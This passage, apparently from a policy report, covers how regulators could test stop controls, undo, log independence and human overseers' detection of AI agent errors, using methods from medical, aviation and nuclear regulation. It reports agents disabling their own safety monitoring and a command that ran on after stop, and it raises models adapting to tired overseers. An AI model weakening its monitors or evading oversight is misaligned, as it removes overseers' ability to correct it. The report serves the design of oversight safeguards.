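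The interface should also confirm that it has received the command. Perez describes a 2013 incident in which a carriage of a London Underground train filled with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An agent's interface should show "stopping" at once, but "stopped" only after the last effect of the agent's actions.

### A safe halted state

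Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the stop to leave a system in a safe state, but does not define "safe state". Machinery standards distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. An agent moving money or data may need a controlled stop. The table lists suggested safe states for a payment and a data migration.

| When the overseer presses stop | Safe halted state |
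|---|---|
| Before the agent sends a payment | No money leaves the account |
| After sending it, but before the bank confirms | The interface marks the outcome as unknown, and the agent does not send the payment again |
| While the agent is copying records to a new system | The old system stays in use with all its records, and a log shows which ones the agent has copied |
| While the agent is switching staff to the new system | Everyone works in the same system, and no new entries are lost |

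The unconfirmed payment is the hardest case, because a restarted agent might pay the same invoice twice. Joshi's solution is to log every state-changing action before it starts. If the log then contains an action with no result, the harness sends the model the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating". An examiner can halt the agent at each point in the table, restart it, and check that the bank has recorded at most one payment.

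A halted agent should also be able to continue if the overseer stopped it by mistake. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a pause that saves the agent's state with a token for resuming. But its definition allows the agent to resume when a time limit runs out. Only a person should be able to restart an agent that a person has stopped, though a time limit may suit an automated check.

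### Undo

To test undo, the examiner saves a copy of the system, lets the agent act, waits, reverses the action and compares the result with the copy. The comparison should cover more than the files, because a restored folder may have lost its sharing settings. The test should also cover every route the agent can use to take the action, since the PocketOS agent used one with no undo period.

Reversing an action takes time as well. *AIR* (2026) tested a system that contains and repairs the damage when an agent causes an incident. Containment and repair typically took about as long as the agent's task. If the storage agent has spent an hour reorganising folders, staff might have to work without some of their files for another hour.

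The result should be a list with an entry for each kind of action instead of a single score. The storage agent might be able to restore a deleted file for seven days, but withdrawing a shared link does not recover copies people have already downloaded.

### Independence

These checks mean little if the agent can change the logs, alerts or stop control they depend on. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

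An examiner can have a scripted agent try to change each of these with every tool and in every mode the product offers. Joshi describes such a test for the file that stores a user's "always allow" choices, where every attempt to write to the file should fail. To catch tools that the provider adds later, an automated test can check the product's full list of tools and fail any that nobody has classified.

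Such a test covers only the routes that the examiner thought of. Keeping the logs and the stop control in a separate account that the agent cannot access is safer, because protection then does not depend on finding every route. But separate safety equipment can also be a target. Perez describes malware built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Investigators found it in 2017, and only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

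### Documented controls and existing standards

Public documentation is much less precise than a bench test would be. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed had a documented stop, but on some business platforms the only option was to halt every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An employee who sees one agent deleting contracts may hesitate to use a control that also interrupts everyone else's work. Two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, gave people no easy way to intervene before the task was finished.

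Records of activity were also patchy. Six agents showed a summary of the model's reasoning but no detailed record of its tool use. Twelve had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Because the Index relies on documentation, Joshi's harness could have counted as having a stop control, even though the command kept running.

ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) offers a basic framework for observing a system's state, transferring control and verifying that this works. Perez also lists the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard whose guidance includes a plan for reversing changes and support for turning features off.

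Perez found a binding stop requirement in just 7 of 40 AI governance instruments, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping an AI system in operation. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume.

An examiner could borrow more specific requirements from machinery safety standards. Under ISO 13850, a single human action must trigger an emergency stop, and the stop must override all other functions. An agent that asks "Are you sure?" before halting would fail the single-action requirement.

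### The overseer's part

Bench tests can measure two of the four probabilities in the formula for a successful intervention: that the interface shows the problem and that the stop takes effect. If the provider raised both to 100% in the original storage example, overseers would still stop only 40% of wrong deletions (0.5 × 0.8), up from about 38%. If either were zero, they would stop none. Failing a bench test can therefore be enough to reject a product, but passing is only weak evidence that overseers would intervene successfully.

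Older industries show how large the remaining gap can be. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators received several high-pressure alarms but attributed them to a familiar, harmless problem, and the resulting gas release killed four workers. Aviation rules require pilots to abandon an unstable landing approach, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time.

The escalator near Boston trapped a second rider in July 2026, five months after the first. Between the two accidents, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to use the emergency buttons, and this time someone stopped the escalator within about two minutes. One case cannot prove that the campaign was the reason, but a bench test of the button would probably have given the same result on both days.

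## How would a regulator run a pass-or-fail trial with human overseers?

Regulators of medical devices, cockpits and nuclear control rooms already judge interfaces by watching people use them. An agent trial could copy most of their method. Setting a pass mark is harder, because the medical and aviation regulators have decided against having one for this kind of test.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects makers of devices such as infusion pumps to run a "human factors validation test". The maker first lists the critical tasks, which are those where a user's mistake could cause serious harm. People then carry out each one with the final version of the device, often on a dummy instead of a patient. The test has to include dim light, competing alarms or other duties if they could affect users in real life.

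Participants must resemble the intended users, and the maker's own employees can rarely take part. Each distinct group of users needs at least 15 participants. If nurses and patients use the same device, they count as two groups, so the test needs at least 30. Participants receive the same training that buyers would, then take a break of an hour or more, because people forget some of what they learn. They must not think aloud during the test, since that would change how they use the device.

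Observers record errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it before it does harm. They then interview the participants. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three people start flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient, and two others say the same screen confused them. The maker redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error when the test is repeated.

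After a failed task, the maker has to find the cause and reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design. Promising to fix the problem in a later version is not enough, and neither is adding a warning or more training, unless new test data show that it works. An error may remain only if reducing it further is impractical and the device's benefits outweigh the risk. FDA gives the example of people who have read the warning but still skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, because "that's just not how I do it".

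An agent provider might say the same about users who approve prompts without reading them. The argument would be weaker, because the provider could reduce the harm without changing users' habits, either by delaying deletions by a day or by limiting what the agent may delete.

The test dates from 2016 and remains in the revised *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the revision brought definitions closer to IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the expectations for validation tests did not fundamentally change.

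Not every medical device needs test data for approval. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains that the maker of a new device without critical tasks can submit its reasons for thinking there are none. If there are critical tasks, whether test data is needed also depends on the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing safeguards. A regulator of agents could apply a similar filter, which would exempt an agent that only summarises public web pages but require a trial for one that deletes files.

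### Cockpits and nuclear control rooms

Through a group called CATA, the aviation authorities of the United States, the EU, Canada and Brazil have agreed on guidance for cockpit trials. A trial needs at least three to five crews, depending on the case, and nobody may tell the crews in advance which failures to expect. Observers look for hesitation and odd strategies as well as errors. Questionnaires alone are not enough, because pilots do not notice all their own mistakes.

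For nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects licensed operators to work through scenarios in a realistic simulator. The applicant must decide beforehand which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help to explain the results.

| Field | Who takes part | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | At least 15 people from each user group | The maker finds the cause, reduces the risk and retests the parts it changed |
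| Cockpits | At least three to five crews | The maker may have to change the design, procedures or training, unless the scenario was unrealistic or the crew lacked training |
| Nuclear control rooms | Licensed operators, in crews of the sizes the plant will use | The applicant corrects the problem before the regulator accepts the design |

CATA also says that a single trial at the end of development is generally not acceptable, because designers need to find and fix problems earlier. An agent provider should likewise run its own trials before the regulator's pass-or-fail trial.

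### Is a numerical pass mark realistic?

FDA asks for 15 people because that is usually enough to find problems. It sets no limit on how often errors may occur. The number draws on an experiment by Faulkner with 60 software users, in which groups of 15 found at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average. Groups of five sometimes found only 55%. With 15 people, a flaw that affects one user in five has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once, but a flaw that affects one in 50 has only a 26% chance.

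The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on cockpit equipment, *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), states more explicitly that it is "not feasible" to set criteria for how often errors may occur in these trials. Nobody has a validated way to predict how likely a pilot is to make an error, and a trial without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too easy.

An agent trial avoids part of this difficulty because the examiner plants a mistake in the agent's work, gives it to every participant, and counts how many catch it. In a cockpit trial, observers have to wait for pilots to make their own mistakes, which may never happen. Office workers with laptops are also easier to recruit than airline crews, as Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers shows. But planted faults are not a random sample of the errors agents make, so overseers who catch 85% of the faults in a test may catch a smaller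 share of the errors they meet at work.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lets applicants base a pass mark on an engineering requirement, an existing system that is already acceptable, a range of earlier systems, or expert judgement. For the storage agent, a regulator could measure how often office staff catch the same wrong deletions when a human assistant proposes them, and require that staff using the agent's interface catch them at least as often. A regulator can also accept a low pass mark, as the EU does in its drowsiness trial, which requires a car to detect only about 40% of episodes.

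### A trial of the storage agent, step by step

Langer and colleagues outline an empirical test of this kind as the alternative to a checklist. The details below are one way to run it for the storage agent. As in the earlier example, overseers must stop at least 80% of wrong deletions and refuse at most 5% of harmless actions.

The regulator first specifies the agent's intended use and users. If the provider sells the agent to small companies whose office staff tidy shared folders, the participants should be office staff. IT administrators would form a second group, because they know more about backups. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed silent defects more than three times as often as beginners, so a provider that could choose the participants could largely determine its score.

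The examiner then lists the errors that could do serious harm, such as deleting the only copy of a contract or making a private folder public. Each type needs a dozen or more variants with different names, sizes and locations. Two people who have not seen the interface confirm from the files that each variant is an error. If an overseer then misses an error because the interface hides it, the miss fairly counts against the product.

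Each fault needs a harmless look-alike, such as a folder of expired drafts whose name also ends in "old". Otherwise, overseers could score well by refusing everything with a suspicious name.

The examiner mixes these actions into normal work on the files of a fictional company. A script replaces the model at the chosen moments, so that everyone who gets a particular fault sees the same version of it. Before the session, participants spend an hour working with the files by hand, because an employee who knows the company's contracts can catch errors that a stranger would miss. During the session, they also answer emails and work to a deadline. The NRC lists the absence of conflict between safety and productivity as a possible limitation of control room trials, and an office trial without these competing demands would have the same weakness.

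Sessions must be long enough for attention to fade. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts than at the start, so a 20-minute trial could make a product look much better than it is. A three-hour session might contain 50 harmless actions and one fault placed at random in the second half.

A rehearsal with a few people shows whether the procedure works, but those people cannot then take part in the real trial. *Looks Fine to Me* left its first six participants out of the analysis because their feedback had led to changes in the interface and the tasks.

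The examiner also has to decide in advance how to count awkward cases.

| What happens | How it counts |
|---|---|
| The overseer refuses or halts the wrong deletion and every file survives | Detection in time |
| The overseer approves it, notices, and restores every file with the product's undo | Detection in time, recorded as a close call |
| The overseer presses stop after files are permanently gone | Miss, recorded as late |
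| The overseer approves it and never notices | Miss |
| The overseer refuses or halts a harmless action | False stop |
| The overseer leaves before the fault appears | No result, and a new participant takes the place |
| The overseer leaves after the fault appears, without responding | Miss |

The last rule matters because people who give up may be the ones who found the interface hardest to use.

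The time to act runs from when the interface first shows the fault to when the stop takes effect. It determines the result only if the action cannot wait. The FDA similarly counts speed for a defibrillator but not for most medical device tasks. At an approval prompt, the time to act, the overseer's confidence and the interview afterwards help explain the result but cannot change a miss into a pass.

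Finally, the examiner compares the two rates with the limits. The limits, the number of participants and the counting rules must be on file before the first session, and nobody may add participants after seeing the results.

The regulator does not have to run every session itself. The FDA reviews tests that manufacturers run and encourages them to send a draft protocol first. The NRC lets the validation team work for the applicant, provided its members had no part in the design. An outside laboratory would be safer for testing agent interfaces, because a provider knows where its own interface is weak and could leave those cases out of the test.

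### How many overseers does it take?

Suppose overseers catch a share *p* of faults. If *n* overseers each face one fault and respond independently, the probability that all of them catch it is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above *p*, a perfect score must be a result that a product with a rate of only *p* would get at most 5% of the time:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

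If fourteen overseers all catch the fault, the trial shows with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above 80% (0.8¹⁴ = 0.044). Thirteen are not quite enough (0.8¹³ = 0.055). If all 15 people in the usual medical sample catch the fault, the result supports only a rate above about 82%.

With a few misses, the trial needs many more people to support the same conclusion.

| Misses | Overseers needed to show more than 80% | More than 90% | More than 95% |
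|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 |
| 3 | 37 | 76 | 153 |

Two misses among 30 people is a detection rate of 93%, yet it only just shows that the true rate is above 80%.

The smallest trial needs only 14 people, but it often fails good products. A product whose overseers truly catch 95% of faults fails it just over half of the time, because a single miss is enough. The same product passes 81% of the time in a trial with 30 people and up to two misses, and 89% of the time with 37 people and up to three. A product whose overseers truly catch 80% of faults passes any of these trials less than 5% of the time.

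That protection weakens if a provider can repeat the trial. A product at exactly 80% has a 4.4% chance of passing the 14-person trial on a single attempt, but about a 20% chance of passing at least once in five. The regulator should therefore require providers to register every attempt and to change the product before a retest.

These figures also assume that each result comes from a different person. Suppose half of all overseers catch every fault and the other half catch none. One careful person who faces 14 faults would then give a perfect score to an interface with a true rate of 50%. If each person faces *m* faults, statisticians can estimate how many independent results the data are worth:

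effective number = total results ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than results from different people) to 1 (identical). If 15 people each face four faults and ρ is 0.3, their 60 results provide about as much information as single results from 32 different people.

*Looks Fine to Me* allows a rough estimate of ρ. Its published totals imply that, of the 35 people with results for both silent defects, 6 fixed both, 13 fixed neither and 16 fixed one. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect about 5, 12 and 18, so ρ was only around 0.1 in this sample. With so few people, though, the true value could be much higher.

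The same correction applies to harmless actions. Thirty overseers who each review 50 of them produce 1,500 results. If they wrongly refuse 45, the false-stop rate is 3%, and the upper limit is about 3.7% if the results are independent. With a ρ of 0.1, the 1,500 results are equivalent to about 254 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 4.8%, just under the 5% allowed.

An average across types of fault can hide a dangerous weakness. If overseers catch every fault of three types but only 20% of the fourth, the average is 80%. Testing each type separately would reveal this, but four trials of 30 people need 120 participants. A product with a true catch rate of 95% on every type would also pass all four only about 44% of the time. With 50 people per type and up to five misses allowed in each trial, its chance of passing all four rises to about 86%, but the regulator needs 200 participants.

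### Telling dangerous actions from harmless ones

Dangerous actions give overseers a stronger impression of danger on average than harmless ones do. The earlier measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-stop rate), is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength of impression above which the overseer refuses an action.

For example, testers in the approval prompt experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and in ordinary use of Claude Code, users refuse 3% of all permission prompts. The z values of these rates are about −1.10 and −1.88, so sensitivity (d′) is about 0.78. If an overseer with that sensitivity saw one dangerous and one harmless command side by side, they would pick out the dangerous one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

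The two figures behind this 0.78 come from different people in different settings, so it doesn't measure anyone's sensitivity. The 3% also includes refusals of commands that were dangerous or unhelpful. The testers' d′ would have been about 0.18 if they had refused 10% of harmless commands, and about 1.23 if they had refused 1%. A trial has to measure both rates in the same sessions.

Yan's study provides both rates for one group of people, who refused about 60% of the excessive actions and 6% of the required ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. The storage agent's limits of 80% and 5% require a d′ of about 2.5, so this group could not meet both limits just by being more or less careful. If they moved their criterion until they caught 80% of the excessive actions, they would also refuse about 17% of the required ones.

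The regulator should still use the two rates as the pass mark, because they are easier to explain and because d′ has no finite value when overseers catch everything. But a provider can use d′ to decide what to fix. Suppose overseers catch 60% of wrong deletions with each of two products. They refuse 1% of harmless actions with the first, which gives a d′ of about 2.6, and 30% with the second, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. A clearer warning in the first product could make overseers a little more suspicious, so that they catch about 82% of wrong deletions while refusing 5% of harmless actions. A warning in the second would mostly add false stops, so the provider would have to show overseers better information about each action.

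### Rare faults

People tend to miss rare faults more often than frequent ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in people who search X-ray images for weapons or tumours. Signal detection theory offers one explanation. If almost every action is harmless, an overseer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should need a stronger impression of danger before refusing. Relative to the midpoint between the two averages, the best place for the criterion moves by

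ln(harmless actions ÷ dangerous actions) ÷ d′

The table shows the effect on an overseer with a d′ of 2 who considers a miss and a false stop equally bad.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Detection rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The overseer is equally good at recognising danger in all three rows. A trial in which half the actions are faulty could therefore produce a detection rate of 84% for an interface that achieves 10% in an office.

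The stakes can offset the effect. If the overseer considers a lost contract 20 times as bad as a needless interruption, the detection rate at 5% returns to about 85%, but the false-stop rate also returns to about 16%.

Real overseers do not calculate like this, and the experiments with agents do not isolate the effect. Yan's participants, who saw faults often, and Anthropic's testers, who each saw one, differed in the expected direction, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

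The remedy is to plant only one fault in each long session. This is slow, because 30 three-hour sessions take 90 hours and produce 30 results. Planting a fault every ten minutes would produce as many results in five hours, but they would be poor evidence about ordinary use. Even one fault among 50 harmless actions is probably more than most users see. To estimate how much the fault rate affects detection, the examiner could show a second group one fault in ten actions and compare the detection rates, but this would require twice as many people.

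### Participants who know they are in a test

People often try harder when someone is watching. NRC warns that participants may also give the answers they think the examiners want, or shape the results to suit their own wishes. A recruiter who dislikes AI, for instance, might refuse more of an agent's actions during a trial than at work.

It helps to hide the trial's purpose from participants, as Anthropic did in its experiment. For the storage agent, the examiner could say the study measures how much time the agent saves. This mild deception needs an ethics review and an explanation afterwards. Each person can take part only once, because they then know what to look for. Professional testers may also warn one another.

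Since overseers will still make some extra effort during the trial, the regulator should add a safety margin. The NRC asks applicants to allow for performance that varies more in real operation than in the test. A regulator that wants a true rate of 80% could require evidence of 85%, which raises the smallest possible trial from 14 people to 19. The size of the margin would be a guess until someone compared trial results with results at work.

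### Paid testers and real overseers

Paid testers may approve too much because they have no files to lose, or they may check more carefully than customers would because they have no other work to get back to. Choosing representative testers is also difficult in aviation. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft manufacturers, made representative pilots one of twelve topics for recommendations on cockpit design and certification. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* notes that industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing these pilots.

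The best remedy is to recruit people who already do the job and have them work on copies of their own company's files, so that they bring knowledge a stranger lacks. This is slow and raises privacy problems, because the examiner would have to look through real contracts to plant convincing faults. The provider must not choose which customers take part, since it would be tempted to pick careful ones. The NRC tells applicants to avoid crews chosen for their good performance and anyone who took part in an earlier evaluation.

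A cheaper option is to give paid testers something to lose, such as a bonus that shrinks with every lost file and every needless interruption. But the bonus would influence the result. If a lost file cost a tester 20 times as much as a needless interruption, the tester would become more suspicious, as in the earlier calculation, even if employees face no such penalty at work. So the examiner would first have to find out how employers treat the two mistakes.

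### Products designed for the test

A provider that knows the planted faults can design for them. If the trial always used signed contracts, the storage agent could show the word "contract" in red, and overseers would pass the trial but still delete the only copy of a tax record.

The examiner should therefore keep the faults secret and draw them at random after the provider has submitted the final version. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for its automated check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried a set of attacks and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which gives better evidence of improvement than repeating the ones Anthropic had studied. The strengthened check caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those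 the earlier version caught.

Keeping the faults secret conflicts with the medical approach, in which the maker studies every failure to find its cause. A provider can't fix a screen without knowing which fault people missed on it. The examiner could reveal the faults after each trial and never use them again. If a trial uses 10 variants from a collection of 200, the collection lasts 20 trials, and someone has to pay for writing and checking the replacements.

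## Does a certificate stay valid when the model, the settings or the overseer changes?

A successful trial provides evidence about one version of an agent and one group of overseers. Afterwards the provider may replace the model, customers may change the settings, and the overseers may get bored or fall out of practice. But a certificate that lapsed with every change would be impractical. If a provider updated its model every month and each trial needed 30 people, the examiner would have to find 360 new participants a year, since nobody can take part twice.

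### Can a regulator certify the interface apart from the model?

Much of an interface is ordinary software, such as the code that pauses the agent, records its actions and restores deleted files. This code can work the same way whichever model chooses the actions, so an examiner can test it with a script in place of the model. The results of a trial with seeded faults also depend less on the model, because the examiner picks the faults. If overseers catch 90% of one kind of wrong deletion, they should catch about as many when a different model makes the same mistake equally often.

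A new model may make different mistakes, though, and fewer of them. Suppose the storage agent makes 20 wrong deletions per 1,000 jobs. Fifteen are easy to spot, such as deleting a folder named "Signed contracts", and five are hard to spot, such as deleting one contract filed among expired drafts. The provider then installs a better model without changing the interface.

| Per 1,000 jobs | Old model | New model, equally alert overseers | New model, less alert overseers |
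|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions (easy + hard) | 15 + 5 | 1 + 4 | 1 + 4 |
| Detection rate (easy, hard) | 90%, 50% | 90%, 50% | 80%, 30% |
| Caught | 16 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Missed | 4 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Overall detection rate | 80% | 58% | 40% |

In the middle column, only the number and mix of errors change. The last column also includes an assumed drop in overseers' attention once errors become rare.

Even in the last column, the company loses fewer contracts than before, so the update has made the product safer. But the detection rate is now half the 80% stated on the certificate. A company that still relied on that figure would expect to lose one contract per 1,000 jobs but would lose three. If it gave the agent four times as much work because the new model seemed reliable, it would lose 12 contracts in the time it used to lose 4.

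A regulator could limit the number of lost contracts instead of setting a detection rate. The new version would pass more easily than the old one, but mostly because of its model. Without overseers, the new version would lose 5 contracts per 1,000 jobs, nearly as few as the old version lost with them.

A faster model can also make the same stop control less useful. In Joshi's test, a command kept running for 26 seconds after the overseer pressed stop. In that time, an agent that deletes one file a second would delete 26 files, and one that deletes ten a second would delete 260.

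Models may also become more persuasive. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often train and evaluate models on people's approval. Tired overseers tend to approve explanations that sound fluent, so training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. They describe this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it. If it happens, the model adapts to overseers' weaknesses, and an old trial result becomes less reliable with each round of training.

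An update to one product can change the oversight task for another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the ratings to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update to the first system could change which patients set off alarms, even though nobody has changed the alarm system and the nurses' screen would still pass the same inspection.

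A regulator should therefore issue the certificate in two parts. The first would cover what the bench tests measure, such as complete logs and a working stop control. It could stay valid after a change of model if the interface builds its displays from logs instead of the model's own account, and the provider could rerun the tests automatically with every release. The second would cover the detection rate and false-stop rate, and would apply only within stated limits on the types and frequency of errors, the agent's speed, the length of its tasks and the number of agents each person oversees.

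### Which changes should trigger a retest?

The response to a change can be a notice, a partial retest or a full retest. For a notice, the provider reports the change and shows that the product is still within its limits. A partial retest repeats only the tests that the change affects, and a full retest repeats every test.

| Change | What could go wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling on a billing page | Nothing that affects oversight | Notice |
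| New model, with errors inside the tested limits | Little, if the provider measured them properly | Notice, with the measurements |
| New model, with rarer, faster or less obvious errors | Overseers miss a larger share | Partial: a human trial using the new errors |
| New tool, such as sending email | New kinds of faults, some of them impossible to undo | Partial: bench tests and a human trial for that tool |
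| Tasks that last a day instead of an hour | Attention fades and traces grow longer | Partial: a human trial with longer tasks |
| Six agents per overseer instead of two | People have less time for every decision | Full |
| Redesigned approval prompt | Overseers get different information | Full |
| Deployer switches off approval prompts | Nobody sees an action before it happens | The certificate does not apply until the prompts are back on |

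To check whether a new model is within the limits, the provider can run it on dummy files with nobody watching. This takes many jobs when errors are rare. If the new storage agent made 5 wrong deletions in 1,000 jobs, its true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 12 per 1,000. At the same rate, 20,000 jobs would produce about 100 errors, enough to show roughly what kinds of errors the model makes.

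A partial retest can use fairly few overseers if its purpose is to catch a large drop in the detection rate. If the rate has fallen to 40%, as in the last column of the storage example, the chance that at least 10 of 14 overseers would still catch the fault is only about 2%. But a small trial could easily miss a drop from 90% to 80%, so several small changes in a row should lead to a full retest.

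Settings need a stricter rule than models because customers can change them in seconds. Many Claude Code sessions already start without permission prompts, so a company could cite a certificate for prompts that its staff never see. The provider could prevent this by making the prompts impossible to turn off in certified versions, or by showing a clear message that the certificate no longer applies when someone turns them off.

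### What Regulation 171 requires after a change

Carmakers also change their software after approval. UNECE Regulation 171 requires them to identify the software that matters for approval with a code called the R171SWIN. They must also explain how to read the code, or the software version if the car does not store the code, so that an inspector can check what a car is running. A similar code for an agent would have to cover the model, its standing instructions and the default settings as well as the interface. Many agents run on the provider's servers, so a customer might not notice that the model has changed.

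The manufacturer must notify the approval authority of every modification to the approved vehicle type. The authority can then accept revised documents if the change is unlikely to have an appreciable adverse effect, extend the approval with or without more tests, or require a new approval. These options are close to the notice, partial retest and full retest proposed here, and the authority chooses among them rather than the manufacturer.

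The yearly report must also distinguish between versions if the manufacturer has made a significant change that affects the figures. A regulator of agents could use such a report to compare oversight before and after an agent switches to a new model.

The figures contain less information about the driver. They include known crashes, the distance driven with the system, how often the system switched itself off and how often the car had to respond to an unavailable driver. Manufacturers do not have to report how many attention warnings drivers received or how many hazards they missed. The recorded number of unavailable drivers could also fall without drivers becoming more attentive, as escalated warnings did among Tesla drivers who had learned to nudge the wheel.

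Authorities normally inspect a manufacturer's production controls every two years to check whether new cars match the approved design. These inspections would not reveal that drivers had become less attentive.

### What the AI Act requires after a change

The AI Act's test is whether a change is a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose. Human oversight is one of those requirements, so a new model that made overseers miss far more errors could qualify. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples but does not mention a new model.

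The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer continues to use the system. CERRE notes that the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, lets providers keep earlier tests of anything the change did not affect, so a partial retest may be enough.

The words "foresee or plan" give providers some control over how often they have to repeat the assessment. In CERRE's example, the vendor of a recruitment system replaces the underlying model with a newer version. Whether this change is substantial depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated it, so a provider benefits from describing future changes broadly. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. CERRE adds that these changes must stay within the limits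 of the original risk assessment.

An oversight certificate could allow planned changes on the same terms. The provider would name the range of error rates, speeds and error types it had tested, and later models within that range would need only a notice. A statement that "we may install newer models" should not be enough, because the regulator would have nothing to measure.

For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so it will usually be the first to judge whether a change it made was substantial. Under Regulation 171, the authority makes that decision.

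It is unclear whether a customer who changes a system's settings has modified the system. In another of CERRE's examples, a personnel department lowers the cut-off for shortlisting applicants through the vendor's own settings page. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidelines, which were still being prepared in June 2026, should list changes to human oversight arrangements among those that may affect compliance. If the Commission agrees, an employer that switches off approval for rejection emails might become the provider of a modified system, with all of a provider's duties.

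Article 14 gives some support to this reading. The European Commission's text requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that gains the power to send emails may therefore need stronger oversight even if every part of its old interface still works.

The Act also requires post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and review experience with their systems to find problems that need correcting. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a common template for the monitoring plan. The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template. Providers will have more freedom to choose what they measure, and some may not measure how well people oversee the system.

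Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to property or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, so overseers could miss most of an agent's errors for months without causing a serious incident.

### When the overseer changes

Changes in the product trigger both sets of rules, but the overseer can change while the product stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand a task to an agent practice it less and gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the agent's work, and beginners may never acquire it. In the storage example, an employee who has not filed a contract for two years may no longer remember which folder holds the only signed copies.

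Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence supports the general concern but does not show how fast the detection rate of someone overseeing an agent would fall. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and requires the user to keep track of a plan as it unfolds.

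People can also improve with practice if they find out what they missed, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did after seeing their first results. Most overseers get no such feedback, because an unnoticed error looks the same as a success.

In the three-month field study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who oversaw a statistics learning assistant without regular feedback. Each week, every tutor had to review at least five of the assistant's conversations with students and comment on its behaviour. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students, too many for anyone to follow live.

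The tutors found the work repetitive and often could not tell whether their comments had any effect. Between weeks 5 and 9, questionnaires showed that only one tutor's sense of mastery grew, and some tutors' declined. In week 9 the researchers added five features, including a filter for choosing conversations, an inbox with comments on the tutors' reviews, and a page for sharing interesting cases. They also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once. Afterwards the sense of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth, though the tutors still doubted whether their work mattered.

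Better morale may not mean better oversight. The tutors liked the filter because it let them pick the most stimulating conversations, but the dull ones may contain just as many errors. Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced the work and did not measure how many errors they caught. The tutors also used the new features for only about three weeks, so some of the improvement may have come from novelty.

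The study also found that the tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave, which would affect any later measurement of the detection rate. One tutor realised they had judged similar behaviour in opposite ways in two chats. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show overseers where they disagree, but that somebody in charge has to decide what counts as an error. In a trial, the examiner does this by choosing the faults, while at work the employer or provider would have to do it.

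Because overseers change, a certificate should expire even if the provider changes nothing. Before renewing it, the examiner could run the trial with people who have used the product for at least six months and compare them with newcomers. If the experienced group did worse, the employer could try the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, such as rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without the agent. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes restoring practice as a straightforward response to loss of skill, at least in principle. It calls loss of skill the most visible of the harms it discusses, because performance assessments can reveal it.

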